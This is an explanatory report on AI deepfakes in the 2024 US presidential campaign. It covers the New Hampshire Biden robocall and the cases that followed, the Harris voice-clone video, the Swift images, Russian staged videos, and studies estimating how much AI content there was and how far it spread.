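# AI deepfakes in the 2024 US presidential campaign and their effect on the election

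## The 2024 election, the warnings about deepfakes and the Biden robocall

The presidential election of November 5, 2024, was the first since cheap software let almost anyone imitate a politician's voice or produce a lifelike picture from a typed sentence. People used that software throughout the campaign. A political consultant sent New Hampshire voters a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, shared a fake advertisement narrated by a synthetic version of Kamala Harris's voice, and Donald Trump posted AI-made pictures of Taylor Swift and her fans. Platforms, researchers and officials have since mostly concluded that such fakes did not materially affect the result. Testing that conclusion requires tracing fakes from their makers to the voters who might act on them, and this report starts with the New Hampshire call because investigators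 and courts have documented it in unusual detail.

### What the words mean

A *deepfake* is an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that realistically shows something that did not happen. An example would be a fake video of a county election official announcing the wrong voting date. A *voice clone* is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. *Securing Election Infrastructure Against the Tactics of Foreign Malign Influence Operations* (2024), from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a case in Slovakia, where a fake recording in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote spread two days before the 2023 election.

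An *AI image* is any picture that AI generates, including ones nobody would mistake for a photograph, such as a candidate riding a lion into battle. A *cheap fake* is misleading media made without AI. In 2019, for example, someone slowed down real footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, so that she seemed to slur her words, and the clip drew millions of views.

Cloning a voice takes two stages. First, a developer trains a neural network on many hours of transcribed speech from many people, until it can turn text into natural-sounding audio. A user then supplies a recording of the target, which may last a minute or less. The software converts the recording into numbers that represent the speaker's pitch, timbre and pace, and uses them to generate speech in that voice from whatever the user types. Presidents are easy targets because hours of clean audio of them are publicly available.

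Most of the image generators people used in 2024 were diffusion models. These models are trained to remove random noise that has been added to captioned pictures. To make a new picture that fits a user's text prompt, the model starts with noise alone and removes it step by step, using the prompt to guide each step.

### The race and the forecasts

Biden, a Democrat, began 2024 as a candidate for re-election against Trump, the Republican former president he had beaten in 2020. After a poor debate performance in June, Biden withdrew on July 21 and endorsed Harris, his vice president, who formally became the nominee on August 5. Anyone making deepfakes of the Democratic candidate therefore had to switch from Biden to Harris about fifteen weeks before the election. Trump won 312 electoral votes to Harris's 226, and 49.8 percent of the popular vote to her 48.3, a lead of about 2.3 million votes.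 Because each state awards its own electors, a deepfake could have changed the outcome by swaying far fewer than 2.3 million people, if they were enough to overturn the margins in the deciding states.

Commentators were calling 2024 the "AI election" before the year began. In January, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Its report linked that ranking to AI tools and to the number of countries about to vote. In May, ABC News obtained an analysis by the Department of Homeland Security. The department thought AI tools likely gave foreign and domestic actors "enhanced opportunities for interference," according to *DHS warns of threats to election posed by artificial intelligence* (Margolin and Pezenik, 2024).

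One official forecast was more modest and has proved more accurate. CISA judged in *Risk in Focus*, a briefing for election officials, that generative AI would probably not introduce new risks in 2024 but might amplify existing ones. Lying to voters about when or whether to vote, for example, is a much older tactic than generative AI.

Lawmakers and researchers had also warned before the 2020 election that a convincing fake video could appear in the final days, and Texas passed a law against deepfake videos in 2019. No such video is known to have mattered in 2020, when the misleading clips that spread most widely were mostly cheap fakes. That was some reason to discount the new warnings, but not a very strong one, because the tools had since changed. A good face swap in 2020 took skill, time and a lot of footage, whereas by early 2024 a web service could clone a voice in minutes.

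### The New Hampshire robocall

The call's message, which played down the New Hampshire primary, was more plausible than it would have been in most years because the primary was already confusing for Democrats. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had removed the state from its traditional early place in the primary calendar, but the state held its primary on January 23 anyway. Biden did not campaign or put his name on the ballot, and his supporters organized a write-in campaign.

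Steve Kramer, a consultant with a get-out-the-vote business, commissioned the call. The fullest account is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone and broadcasting regulator, which drew on subpoenaed emails and an interview with Kramer. On Friday, January 19, he asked a company named Voice Broadcasting for a Sunday-night robocall, "probably 25k" in size. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician ran it through the website of the voice-synthesis company ElevenLabs, and by 10:13 Kramer had two versions of the recording. Kramer's father sent the magician $150.

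The fake Biden voice complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats and independents to vote in the Republican primary, and called this "a bunch of malarkey," a phrase Kramer chose because people associate it with Biden. It asked listeners to save their vote for the fall, saying, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." That was false, since people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election.

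Kramer told investigators he wanted the caller ID to show a local number because people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer one. He used the number of the treasurer of the group behind the Biden write-in effort, whom he had picked from federal campaign filings. Fortune (2024) identified her as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. She had nothing to do with the call. Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening, well short of the 25,000 that Kramer had first mentioned. Some of the calls reached answering machines, so it is unknown how many people heard the whole message.

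Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, with roughly 64 percent of the vote to about 20 percent for his nearest rival, Representative Dean Phillips.

Nobody appears to have measured the call's effect on turnout, and it would be hard to do now because the primary was too unusual to compare fairly with earlier ones. But the operation made only 9,581 calls. Even if each had reached a different Biden supporter and kept that person at home, Biden would still have won easily, because he finished more than 50,000 votes ahead of Phillips. The true effect must have been far smaller than 9,581 votes. Television networks were reporting the fake by Monday, January 22, the day before the vote, and the White House confirmed that Monday that Biden had not recorded it.

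The court record describes the reactions of only three recipients, all voters who sued. According to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), all three realized that the caller was not Biden, and all three voted. People who join a voting-rights lawsuit are unlikely to be typical recipients, so this is weak evidence that the call fooled no one. Still, two years of litigation produced no finding that any particular voter stayed home because of the call.

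### What happened to Kramer

Kramer admitted arranging the call and said he had meant it as a warning about AI. The state and federal cases against him had very different outcomes.

New Hampshire had no law on AI in political messages, so prosecutors relied on older ones. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor charges of impersonating a candidate, based on 13 residents who had received the call. By the time of the verdict in June 2025 there were 11 of each, and the jury acquitted the consultant of them all. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that his lawyers called the primary a straw poll without the national party's approval, to which the suppression law did not apply. They also argued that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not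 a declared candidate in the primary. The acquittal depended on the peculiarities of one primary and two statutes, not on a defense of voice cloning itself, so it is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a similar call before a general election.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for falsifying the caller ID, which federal law forbids when the caller intends to defraud or cause harm. The cloned voice was evidence of that intent, but he would have broken the same law if he had used a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled with the agency for $1 million.

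Kramer has refused to pay the fine and may never have to. In June 2026, in a case about telephone companies, the Supreme Court held that an FCC fine is not binding by itself. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that if someone refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue and prove the case from scratch in federal court. The department does not appear to have sued Kramer.

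The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting-rights group, and the three voters filed the civil suit in March 2024 under the Voting Rights Act, the federal law on automated calls and two state laws. Kramer never appeared, and the court entered a default judgment against him in November 2025. It awarded each voter $2,500 in statutory damages, tripled to $7,500 because he had acted knowingly. According to the League, the judgment also bars him from running such calls in any US election. The group has called the judgment a critical precedent, which seems overstated because Kramer did not contest the case. He told a reporter, in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2025), that he would not pay this either and had ignored the suit because "I was already acquitted on 22 counts."

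### The rules in force by November 2024

In the one quick federal response to the robocall, the FCC ruled on February 8, 2024, that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which generally requires a caller to have the recipient's consent before playing such a voice. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI (2024)*, a law-firm briefing, notes that such calls remain legal within the same limits as other recorded calls, although many headlines announced a ban. The ruling did not cover fakes on social media, and the FCC did not finish a separate proposal on broadcast political ads before the election.

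The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, declined to write new rules on deceptive AI content, which the advocacy group Public Citizen had petitioned for in July 2023. Instead, on September 19, 2024, the commissioners voted to confirm that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). That ban only stops candidates and their agents from posing as an opponent in a damaging way, and anyone from posing as a candidate or party to raise money. It did not cover a private citizen who posted a clone of a candidate's voice without asking for donations. Congress had several bills on the subject but passed none.

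That left regulation to the states. Five had laws on political deepfakes before 2024, and Public Citizen's *Twenty States Enact Laws to Regulate Political Deepfakes* (2024) counted fifteen more that year. Delaware became the twentieth in the last weeks before the election. The R Street Institute, a think tank, classified 18 of the 20 as disclosure laws, which allow AI content if it carries a label. Texas and Minnesota banned deepfakes outright close to an election. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Elections* (Hooshidary and Kuckuk, 2024) noted that the Texas ban covered the last 30 days and mentioned only video, so it was unclear whether it applied to a cloned voice on the telephone. California passed a broader ban in September 2024, but a federal judge blocked it on October 2 as a probable violation of free speech.

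Of the seven swing states, only Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin had a deepfake law by election day. The number of states with such laws in effect had grown to 29 by August 2026, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Courts have struck down the laws in California and Hawaii.

### From a fake to a changed result

A deepfake can change who wins only if it reaches voters, some of them believe it, and enough of those believers switch their vote or stay home as a result.

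The New Hampshire call completed the first two steps for very little money. It went to 9,581 phone numbers, and an unknown share of the people called heard it. There is no count of those who believed it and no documented case of a voter who obeyed it.

Only some of the people who see a fake believe it, and only some of those change their vote. If, to use invented numbers, ten million people saw a fake, a fifth of them believed it, and one believer in a hundred voted differently as a result, 20,000 votes would change across fifty states, and some of them may go in the direction the faker did not want. Many of the ten million will also have chosen a candidate long before, and a fake that confirms their existing views won't gain that candidate a vote.

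## The Harris video, the Taylor Swift images and the Russian videos

The New Hampshire robocall went to fewer than 10,000 telephone numbers. Six months later, one post on X containing a cloned voice of Kamala Harris got more than 123 million views, mainly because it was posted by Elon Musk, the platform's owner. Donald Trump also had a large following when he posted pictures of Taylor Swift and her fans in August. The Russian group behind several fake videos that autumn had no such audience and relied on anonymous accounts, invented news sites and Americans who repeated what they found there.

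### A parody loses its label

Harris released her first campaign advertisement on July 25, 2024. The next day Christopher Kohls, a conservative YouTuber who calls himself Mr Reagan, posted an altered version. He kept many of the pictures and the "Harris for President" branding, added genuine old clips of her, and replaced her narration with a synthetic voice. Two specialists in AI-generated media examined the audio and confirmed that AI had produced much of it, according to *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* (Swenson, 2024). The voice says that Harris is the candidate because Joe Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate," calls her a "diversity hire," and says she doesn't know the first thing about running the country.

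Kohls labeled the video a parody on both YouTube and X. Musk, who had endorsed Trump earlier that month, shared it that evening with only the words "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. Viewers could find the label by clicking through to Kohls's post, but Musk didn't direct them there. X had counted the 123 million views by July 29. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so the figure includes repeat viewings and people who scrolled past.

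The Harris campaign responded by accusing Musk and Trump of "fake, manipulated lies." Musk later posted the video again, this time with Kohls's caption, and added that "parody is legal in America," according to Euronews' *Musk shares manipulated video of Kamala Harris*.

### Whether the post broke X's rule

Swenson reported that X's policy barred users from posting fabricated, altered or misleadingly presented media if it was likely to mislead people and cause harm. The policy exempted memes and satire that did not cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media."

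The video was plainly synthetic, so the case against Musk's post depended on the claim that viewers would mistake it for real. He had removed the only label identifying it as a parody, and the video paired a good imitation of Harris's voice with real campaign footage. Rob Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, told Swenson that most people would believe the video was real because it repeated things they had already heard about Harris. Weissman's group was campaigning for deepfake laws at the time, and he offered no evidence from viewers.

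Musk defended the video as satire, and the script supports that defense, since it has Harris call herself a diversity hire, which candidates do not do in their own advertisements. Indicator, a newsletter that covers online deception, described the clip as "more meme than misinformation." It doubted that anyone had believed Harris really called Biden the "ultimate Deep State puppet," or at least that a warning label would have helped anyone who did.

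Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, also expected most people to realize that the voice was not Harris's, but he thought the fake voice made the video "that much more powerful." If he is right, a deepfake might affect even viewers who know it is fake, much as a cruel impression can shape how people see a politician. Neither Farid nor Weissman was reporting a test on viewers, however. The best evidence available seems to be the absurdity of the script, which suggests that few people took the whole advertisement as genuine. Some may still have believed a single line, especially if they saw only a few seconds.

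X left the post up. The company usually handles misleading posts through Community Notes, which are corrections written by volunteers. X displays a note only if people who normally disagree with each other rate it helpful. Volunteers proposed notes for Musk's post, but none had appeared by that Sunday afternoon. Indicator attributed this to a partisan fight among the raters, a predictable weakness of a system that needs agreement across party lines.

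YouTube did little better with the labeled original. It had promised in March to label AI-made election videos prominently, but viewers of Kohls's video had to open the full description to see the label. Companies selling voice-cloning tools had also promised to block clones of elected officials, but the video still contained a clone of Harris's voice.

### California's laws and Kohls's lawsuit

California governor Gavin Newsom said the video should be illegal. On September 17 he signed two bills on election deepfakes and announced that he had made it illegal. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the group representing him.

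The first law, AB 2839, took effect immediately. It applied to people who distributed digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, if the content was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of election. Anyone who received such content could sue for damages. The law allowed parody with a disclaimer, but Kohls's lawyers said the required text was too large to fit on his videos.

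The second law, AB 2655, required platforms with at least a million users in California to let users report deceptive election content, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove or label content that met the definition. It was not due to take effect until January 2025, so it could not have restricted anything during the presidential campaign.

In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Fortune, 2024). He left the part on audio-only content in place, which would have covered something like the New Hampshire robocall (docket published by Pollard, 2025). In August 2025 he struck down the whole law.

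Mendez explained his reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). The law treated speech differently according to its content and viewpoint, since it banned fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed equally deceptive ones that flattered the candidate. Courts allow such a law only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, but found that California had less restrictive options, such as punishing only lies about when and where to vote or letting only the injured candidates sue. He also found the law too vague, partly because the state's lawyers could not say whether it covered Kohls's video.

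Two parts of that reasoning fit poorly with the events of 2024. In finding a compelling interest, the judge cited the Biden robocall as a real deepfake that had deceived voters, although the later civil suit over the call identified no voter it had fooled. He also accepted evidence that Community Notes was a workable alternative to censorship, but it had produced no note on Musk's post while the post was gathering its 123 million views. Neither point makes AB 2839 constitutional, because a law can be too broad even when the alternatives work badly.

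Mendez struck down AB 2655 on August 5, 2025, for a different reason. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Mendez ruled that deciding what to remove or label is a publisher's work, which Section 230 shields from state law. He also thought compliance would be nearly impossible, because platforms would have had to know what at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections, and perhaps hundreds of thousands of elected officials, had or had not said. He did not decide whether the law violated free speech.

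California appealed the AB 2655 ruling in September 2025. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed in March, cites the Harris video as a hard case, saying some people would reasonably consider it satire. Kohls and other plaintiffs argue in a separate brief that the state never proved such content had deceived a single voter, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. The video is still on YouTube, now labeled as both parody and "altered or synthetic content."

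### The Taylor Swift images

On August 18, 2024, Trump posted a set of screenshots on his social network, Truth Social, with the words "I accept!", as if Swift had endorsed him, which she had not. Only some of the pictures were AI-generated, although many news reports said they all were.

One screenshot showed a mock news story claiming that Swift's fans, known as Swifties, were turning to Trump after the authorities foiled an Islamic State plot against one of her concerts. The plot was real, and organizers had canceled her Vienna shows that month because of it. The story's pictures of young women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts were AI-generated. The word "satire" on the screenshot was still visible in Trump's post. Some of the AI-generated pictures of fans came from the John Milton Freedom Foundation, a small Texas nonprofit that promoted right-wing social media personalities.

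The set also included photographs of a real Trump supporter, a college student who had worn a "Swifties for Trump" shirt to one of his rallies in Wisconsin in June. These pictures were neither deepfakes nor cheap fakes, but placing them among the invented fans made Trump's following among Swift fans look larger than anyone had shown it to be.

The picture that mattered most to Swift imitated a famous army recruiting poster. It showed her dressed as Uncle Sam, with a caption saying that Taylor wanted people to vote for Donald Trump. News organizations generally called it AI-generated, and Swift later did too, but its origin is uncertain. Someone could have pasted her face onto the old design with ordinary editing software. However it was made, it fits the definition of a deepfake poorly, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph of a real event. Trump's caption, more than the artwork,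 made it a false claim about whom she supported.

Trump told Fox Business a few days later that other people had made the images and he knew nothing about them. His post has no public view count comparable to the one for Musk's. News coverage spread the pictures well beyond Truth Social, usually explaining that the endorsement was false.

Swift responded on September 10, shortly after Harris and Trump debated on television. In an Instagram post endorsing Harris, she wrote that the false AI version of her had stirred her fears about the technology and persuaded her to be open about how she would vote. "The simplest way to combat misinformation is with the truth," she added. She also shared a link to vote.gov, the federal site that directs people to their state's registration page.

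The General Services Administration, which runs the site, counted 405,999 visitors through her link in the 24 hours it was live. The site normally had about 30,000 visitors a day. The agency could not see which visitors later registered, because people register with their states. Some were probably already registered, too young to vote, or just curious.

Swift had backed Biden in 2020 and might well have endorsed Harris without the fake images. But her own explanation suggests that the images affected what she said, and possibly when she said it. They are therefore one of the few AI fakes in the campaign with a traceable consequence, which was bad for Trump, who had shared them.

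### The Russian videos

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-1516 made the best-known Russian fakes of the campaign. Its usual method was to film or fabricate a supposed witness, publish the story through an obscure account or a website made to look like a local news outlet, and get larger accounts to repeat it. This is a covert influence operation, a campaign that hides who is behind its messages. Hiding the source matters because few Americans would knowingly trust a story about Harris from Russian operatives.

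In early September a website posing as a San Francisco television station called KBSF-TV published a video in which a woman in a wheelchair said that Harris had hit her with a car in 2011, when she was 13, and driven away. The station did not exist, and the picture of the damaged car came from a 2018 report of a crash in Guam. Microsoft said on September 17 that the woman was an actor and that the video had drawn millions of views. US intelligence officials told reporters the following week that Russian influence operatives had staged it.

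The ballot video appeared on Thursday, October 24. It showed someone's hands opening mail ballots, supposedly in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and tearing up those cast for Trump. Pennsylvania was the largest swing state, and Trump had long claimed that Democrats used mail ballots to cheat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) noted several mistakes in the video, including envelopes of the wrong color. Members of the public reported the video, and local officials and police debunked it within three hours, according to Fortune (2024).

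Federal agencies attributed the video unusually quickly. A day later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Joint ODNI, FBI, and CISA Statement* (2024) said that Russian actors had "manufactured and amplified" it, a judgment based partly on the actors' earlier work. The statement did not mention AI. PhillyVoice's *Fake Bucks County mail-in ballot video was made by 'Russian actors'* (2024) called the video a "staged clip," and its content also suggests that it was filmed rather than generated with AI. The video-generation tools then open to the public made clips of a few seconds and usually garbled printed text, whereas anyone with a printer, some envelopes and a camera could have filmed this scene.

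A week later, a video appeared in which men claimed to be from Haiti and to be voting illegally in several Georgia counties. In their *Joint ODNI, FBI, and CISA Statement on Russian Election Influence Efforts* (2024), the agencies again said that Russian actors had "manufactured" it. The word doesn't specify how the video was made, but it fits a filmed performance at least as well as an AI-generated one.

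The false accusation against Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, is harder to classify. In a mid-October video, a man gave the name of a real former student at the Minnesota high school where Walz had taught and accused Walz of sexually abusing him. Microsoft counted more than five million views on X in the first 24 hours. The real former student told The Washington Post that he was not the man in the video. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University professor who studies Russian disinformation, had linked the video to Russian groups, and he told CyberScoop that some of the same people were behind the ballot video.

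Intelligence officials said on October 22 that Russian actors had created the content about Walz and that it showed signs of manipulation. The Treasury Department also used the word "manipulated" in December, when it imposed sanctions on a Moscow organization, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, over the accusation. Manipulation could mean an AI face swap, a synthetic voice or conventional editing of an actor's performance. AI is more likely here than in the ballot video, but these descriptions do not confirm that it was used.

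Russian operatives used AI in 2024. Intelligence officials said in September that Russia had produced more AI content about the election than any other foreign country, and the Treasury accused the Moscow center of using AI to fill a large network of imitation news sites. Microsoft described an AI-altered video in which Harris appeared to insult Trump. But the hit-and-run video, which drew far more attention than most of the group's output, depended on a performer reading a script.

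Later accounts have often failed to distinguish staged videos from AI-generated ones. WIRED's October report on the Walz accusation introduced Storm-1516 as a network notorious for "deepfake whistleblower videos," a month after Microsoft had identified the woman in the hit-and-run video as an actor. The Treasury's announcement likewise focused on deepfakes in describing the Moscow operation. A staged video can deceive voters just as well as a synthetic one, but the distinction matters greatly when estimating what AI added to the campaign, because Russia could have made the hit-and-run and ballot videos without it.

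## How many deepfakes there were and how far they spread

The Harris video and the Swift images became famous partly because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how common deepfakes were. Several teams tried to count deepfakes, and their estimates of AI's share in 2024 range from less than 1 percent to more than 12 percent, mainly because they measured AI's share of different things.

### Meta's figure

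The lowest estimate comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. During the major elections of 2024, including those in the United States, India, Mexico and the European Union, AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, published the figure after the US election in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*.

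Clegg gave neither a separate US figure nor the underlying counts, so outsiders cannot check the percentage. It includes only AI content about politics or social topics, but the total it is measured against apparently includes false posts on any subject. A deepfake was also counted only if a fact-checker noticed it.

Still, a low figure is plausible, because people had plenty of ways to mislead voters without AI. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, found AI in some of the election media it examined, but many of the viral pieces were "cheap fakes", which are made without AI. Some of the most prominent foreign material also spread little on Meta's platforms. According to Clegg, the fictitious election videos that US officials linked to Russia appeared on X and Telegram, and few Americans reposted them on Meta's.

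Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden or the two vice-presidential candidates in the month before the election. The refusals are evidence of demand for such images, but they can't be counted as 590,000 attempted deceptions, because one person could make dozens of requests and many users probably wanted a joke. Anyone Meta refused could also try another company's tool.

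### AI images on X

Chen, Ye and colleagues at the University of Southern California (USC) estimated a much larger share for X in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (2025). They started with 24.7 million posts from July 1 to September 30, 2024, that matched election keywords. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each of the roughly 2.5 million attached images was AI-generated. For the text, they trained a separate classifier on tweets by people and by chatbots. They judged 12.33 percent of the images and 1.37 percent of the posts to be AI-generated.

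The researchers did not assess whether the images were realistic or misleading, so most of these pictures may not have been deepfakes. The 12.33 percent also leaves out about 9.5 percent of the images, for which GPT-4o gave no usable answer, apparently because many were sensitive. Counting those images, the AI-made share of the total would be between about 11 percent, if none of them was AI-made, and about 21 percent, if all of them were.

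Detector errors could matter as much. The team tested GPT-4o on 1,200 AI images and 1,200 others, and its F1 score was 0.96. F1 combines the share of AI images a detector catches with the share of flagged images that are AI-made. As an illustration, assume GPT-4o misjudges 4 percent of each kind. In a set of 1,000 images, 90 of them AI-made, it would catch about 86 of the 90 and wrongly flag about 36 of the other 910. The measured share of AI images would be 12.2 percent, when the true share is 9 percent.

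If *p* is the true share, the measured share is 0.96*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*). A measured share of 12.33 percent therefore implies a true share of about 9 percent, and nearly three in ten of the flagged images would be false alarms. The real error rates could be higher or lower, because the ordinary pictures in the test came from a general collection of web images, which may not resemble the screenshots, posters and edited photographs common in political posts.

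The text figure is much less reliable. The text classifier also scored 0.96 in testing, but it flagged only 1.37 percent of posts on X. If it had wrongly flagged 4 percent of human-written posts, it would have flagged at least 4 percent of all posts, so its false positive rate must have been lower than that in practice. The published results do not include how many of the flagged posts were actually AI-made.

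About 88,000 accounts shared at least one AI image, and 10 percent of them accounted for 80 percent of the AI images shared. Chen and colleagues examined the 128 accounts that most consistently got reposts for AI images. They classed 64 as right-leaning and 24 as left-leaning, and found no clear affiliation for the other 40. About 83 percent subscribed to X Premium, which gives users' replies priority.

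Because of that concentration, 12 percent is a poor estimate of what a typical user saw. Someone who followed several of these accounts could have seen AI images all day, while someone who followed none might have seen very few. The study also found that 23 percent of the users who shared images had shared at least one AI image, but this number is especially sensitive to detector error. At a 4 percent false-alarm rate, a person who posted 20 ordinary photographs would have a better-than-even chance of being counted in that group.

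### AI images on Instagram

The estimate for Instagram is lower. *The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth College study, collected 239,526 images from election-related posts between April 5 and August 9, 2024. An OpenAI detection tool classified 5.2 percent of them as AI-made. Two research assistants checked 500 random images by hand and found that the study's automatic labels, for AI and for various topics, were about 85 to 92 percent accurate. The 5.2 percent figure is only a rough estimate, because even the lowest error rate, 8 percent, is larger than the figure itself.

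After adjusting for an account's number of followers and the subject of the post, the Dartmouth team also found that AI images attracted fewer likes and comments than other images. Memes, which usually pair a picture with a caption in a familiar joke format, attracted more. AI images that were also memes got an extra boost, but about 85 percent of the memes contained no AI.

A likely explanation is that people share a political picture because they like the joke or agree with the point, and care less about how it was made. The study can't establish this, since accounts that use AI may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. But its results are evidence against the idea that AI images spread unusually well simply because they are AI-made.

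### Why "under 1 percent" and "12 percent" can both be right

Meta's figure is a share of misinformation, while the USC figure is a share of all images in election posts. Suppose a platform has 10,000 election images and 1,200 are AI-made, nearly all of them jokes, heroic portraits or decoration. Fact-checkers on the same platform rate 500 posts as false. Most of the 500 are misleading text or real footage with a wrong caption, and only four use AI. AI then accounts for 12 percent of the images and 0.8 percent of the misinformation.

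The two figures also come from different companies, countries and months, so the real difference between X and Meta's platforms could be larger or smaller than it looks. The figures are still compatible. The USC figure is the better starting point for estimating how often voters encountered AI pictures, while Meta's is closer to measuring how much AI added to the supply of falsehoods.

### The August peak

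Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), working mainly at Northwestern University, collected individual cases for *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* from a research database of political deepfakes, from fact-checking organizations and from Google alerts for the word "deepfake." They found 414 candidates and kept 231 after removing those that had disappeared from the internet, fell outside May to December 2024 or came from unsuitable sites.

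The 231 deepfakes consist of 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio recordings, though a video with a fake soundtrack could count as both video and audio. Trump appeared in 111, Harris in 79, Musk in 38 and Biden in 20. The paper calls these people targets, but it classifies deepfakes by whom they depict, so a flattering picture of Trump would count the same as an insulting one. The collection cannot show how common deepfakes were because it has no larger total to compare them with.

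The dataset's strangest feature is that its deepfakes cluster in a few days. The team found none from most days, but 50 from August 18 alone. Nearly two-thirds of the 231 deepfakes (149) came from six days between August 14 and August 20.

Postiglione and colleagues compared the dates with 21 campaign events, such as debates, rallies and conventions. They concluded that deepfakes clustered around these events and tended to appear three or four days beforehand, perhaps because their makers were preparing for the events. The evidence is weak because the tests that produced the strongest results counted any day within a week of an event as near it. The events were so frequent that every day from June 20 to August 29 qualified, so a spike on almost any summer day would have seemed to confirm the theory.

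The three-to-four-day lead also seems to come almost entirely from the August 18 peak. The paper dates the start of the Democratic convention to August 21, three days after that peak, but the convention opened on August 19. Harris accepted the nomination there on August 22, four days after the peak. The correlations are small, at 0.17 and 0.21, and the paper calls the pattern "not very strong." If big events prompted people to make deepfakes, there should also have been a surge before the September debate or election day. The researchers found no surge before the debate, and in the week before the election they recorded no deepfakes that depicted politicians from only one party.

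The release of a new image generator better matches the start of the peak. On August 13, Musk's company xAI gave paying X users an image generator inside its chatbot, Grok, which readily drew famous politicians, and the run of high counts began the next day. Musk was the third most depicted person, which might be expected if X users were trying out his product, though he was also campaigning for Trump. The paper doesn't mention Grok. Grok also can't explain the whole pattern, because it remained available after August 20, when the count collapsed.

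The way the team found its cases could explain the collapse. Journalists and fact-checkers had a reason to publish pictures from a controversial new tool in its first week, and an alert for the word "deepfake" would have picked up many of them at once. A month later, another AI picture of Trump was hardly newsworthy. The team acknowledges that its sources may be biased and that spikes might reflect public attention, but it does not test whether those sources gathered the August images in batches, even though the dataset records where each case came from. Without that test, the best guess is that Grok set off a real burst of image-making and that press attention exaggerated its size.

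The burst of deepfakes in the week before the convention averaged about 22,800 likes each, compared with nearly 61,000 for those from the rest of the period. Engagement peaked on July 21, the day Biden withdrew, when the few collected from that day averaged 79.9 million views. A single popular post can therefore matter more than fifty pictures on one day, as Musk's sharing of the Harris video also suggests.

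### What the counts missed

The USC and Dartmouth teams both measured still images, and the USC team also measured text. Neither team would have counted the cloned voice in the Harris video, the New Hampshire robocall, or anything people sent by text message, email or WhatsApp. Independent researchers cannot search private messages, and companies that run encrypted services cannot read the messages sent on them.

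Researchers were also losing access to public posts. The Dartmouth team relied on CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for searching public posts, which the company shut down on August 14, the first of the six peak days in the Northwestern data. CrowdTangle could have helped researchers check whether AI images really surged on Instagram that week. On X, the USC team could test for automated behavior only in accounts created before May 2023, because X had closed the data service that the test depended on.

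Collections built from fact-checks also miss any deepfake that nobody recognized as fake. Such a deepfake is unlikely to have reached tens of millions of people, because posts that popular attract people who want to check them. A convincing voice message to a few thousand voters in one county could more easily have gone unrecorded.

### Volume since 2024

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of views that went to AI images, which none of these American counts did. The researchers checked images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit over six days around the federal election of April 28, 2025. Their detector flagged 5.9 percent of the images as AI-generated overall and 7.9 percent on X. Like the USC team, they counted any AI image, including harmless ones.

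They also reported that, on images from the same platforms, the detector wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of real images and missed 22.1 percent of AI-made ones. Correcting for both errors raises the overall estimate to about 6.6 percent, whereas the illustrative correction lowered the USC figure.

On X, the flagged images received only 0.5 percent of all views, and the politically harmful ones received 0.1 percent. Most of the accounts that posted many AI images had small followings. Realistic fabricated scenes, the pictures most likely to deceive people, were less common but drew more views than most other kinds of political AI image. If X worked similarly in 2024, AI's share of what Americans saw there was far below 12 percent, though a few posts from an account as large as Musk's could have raised it.

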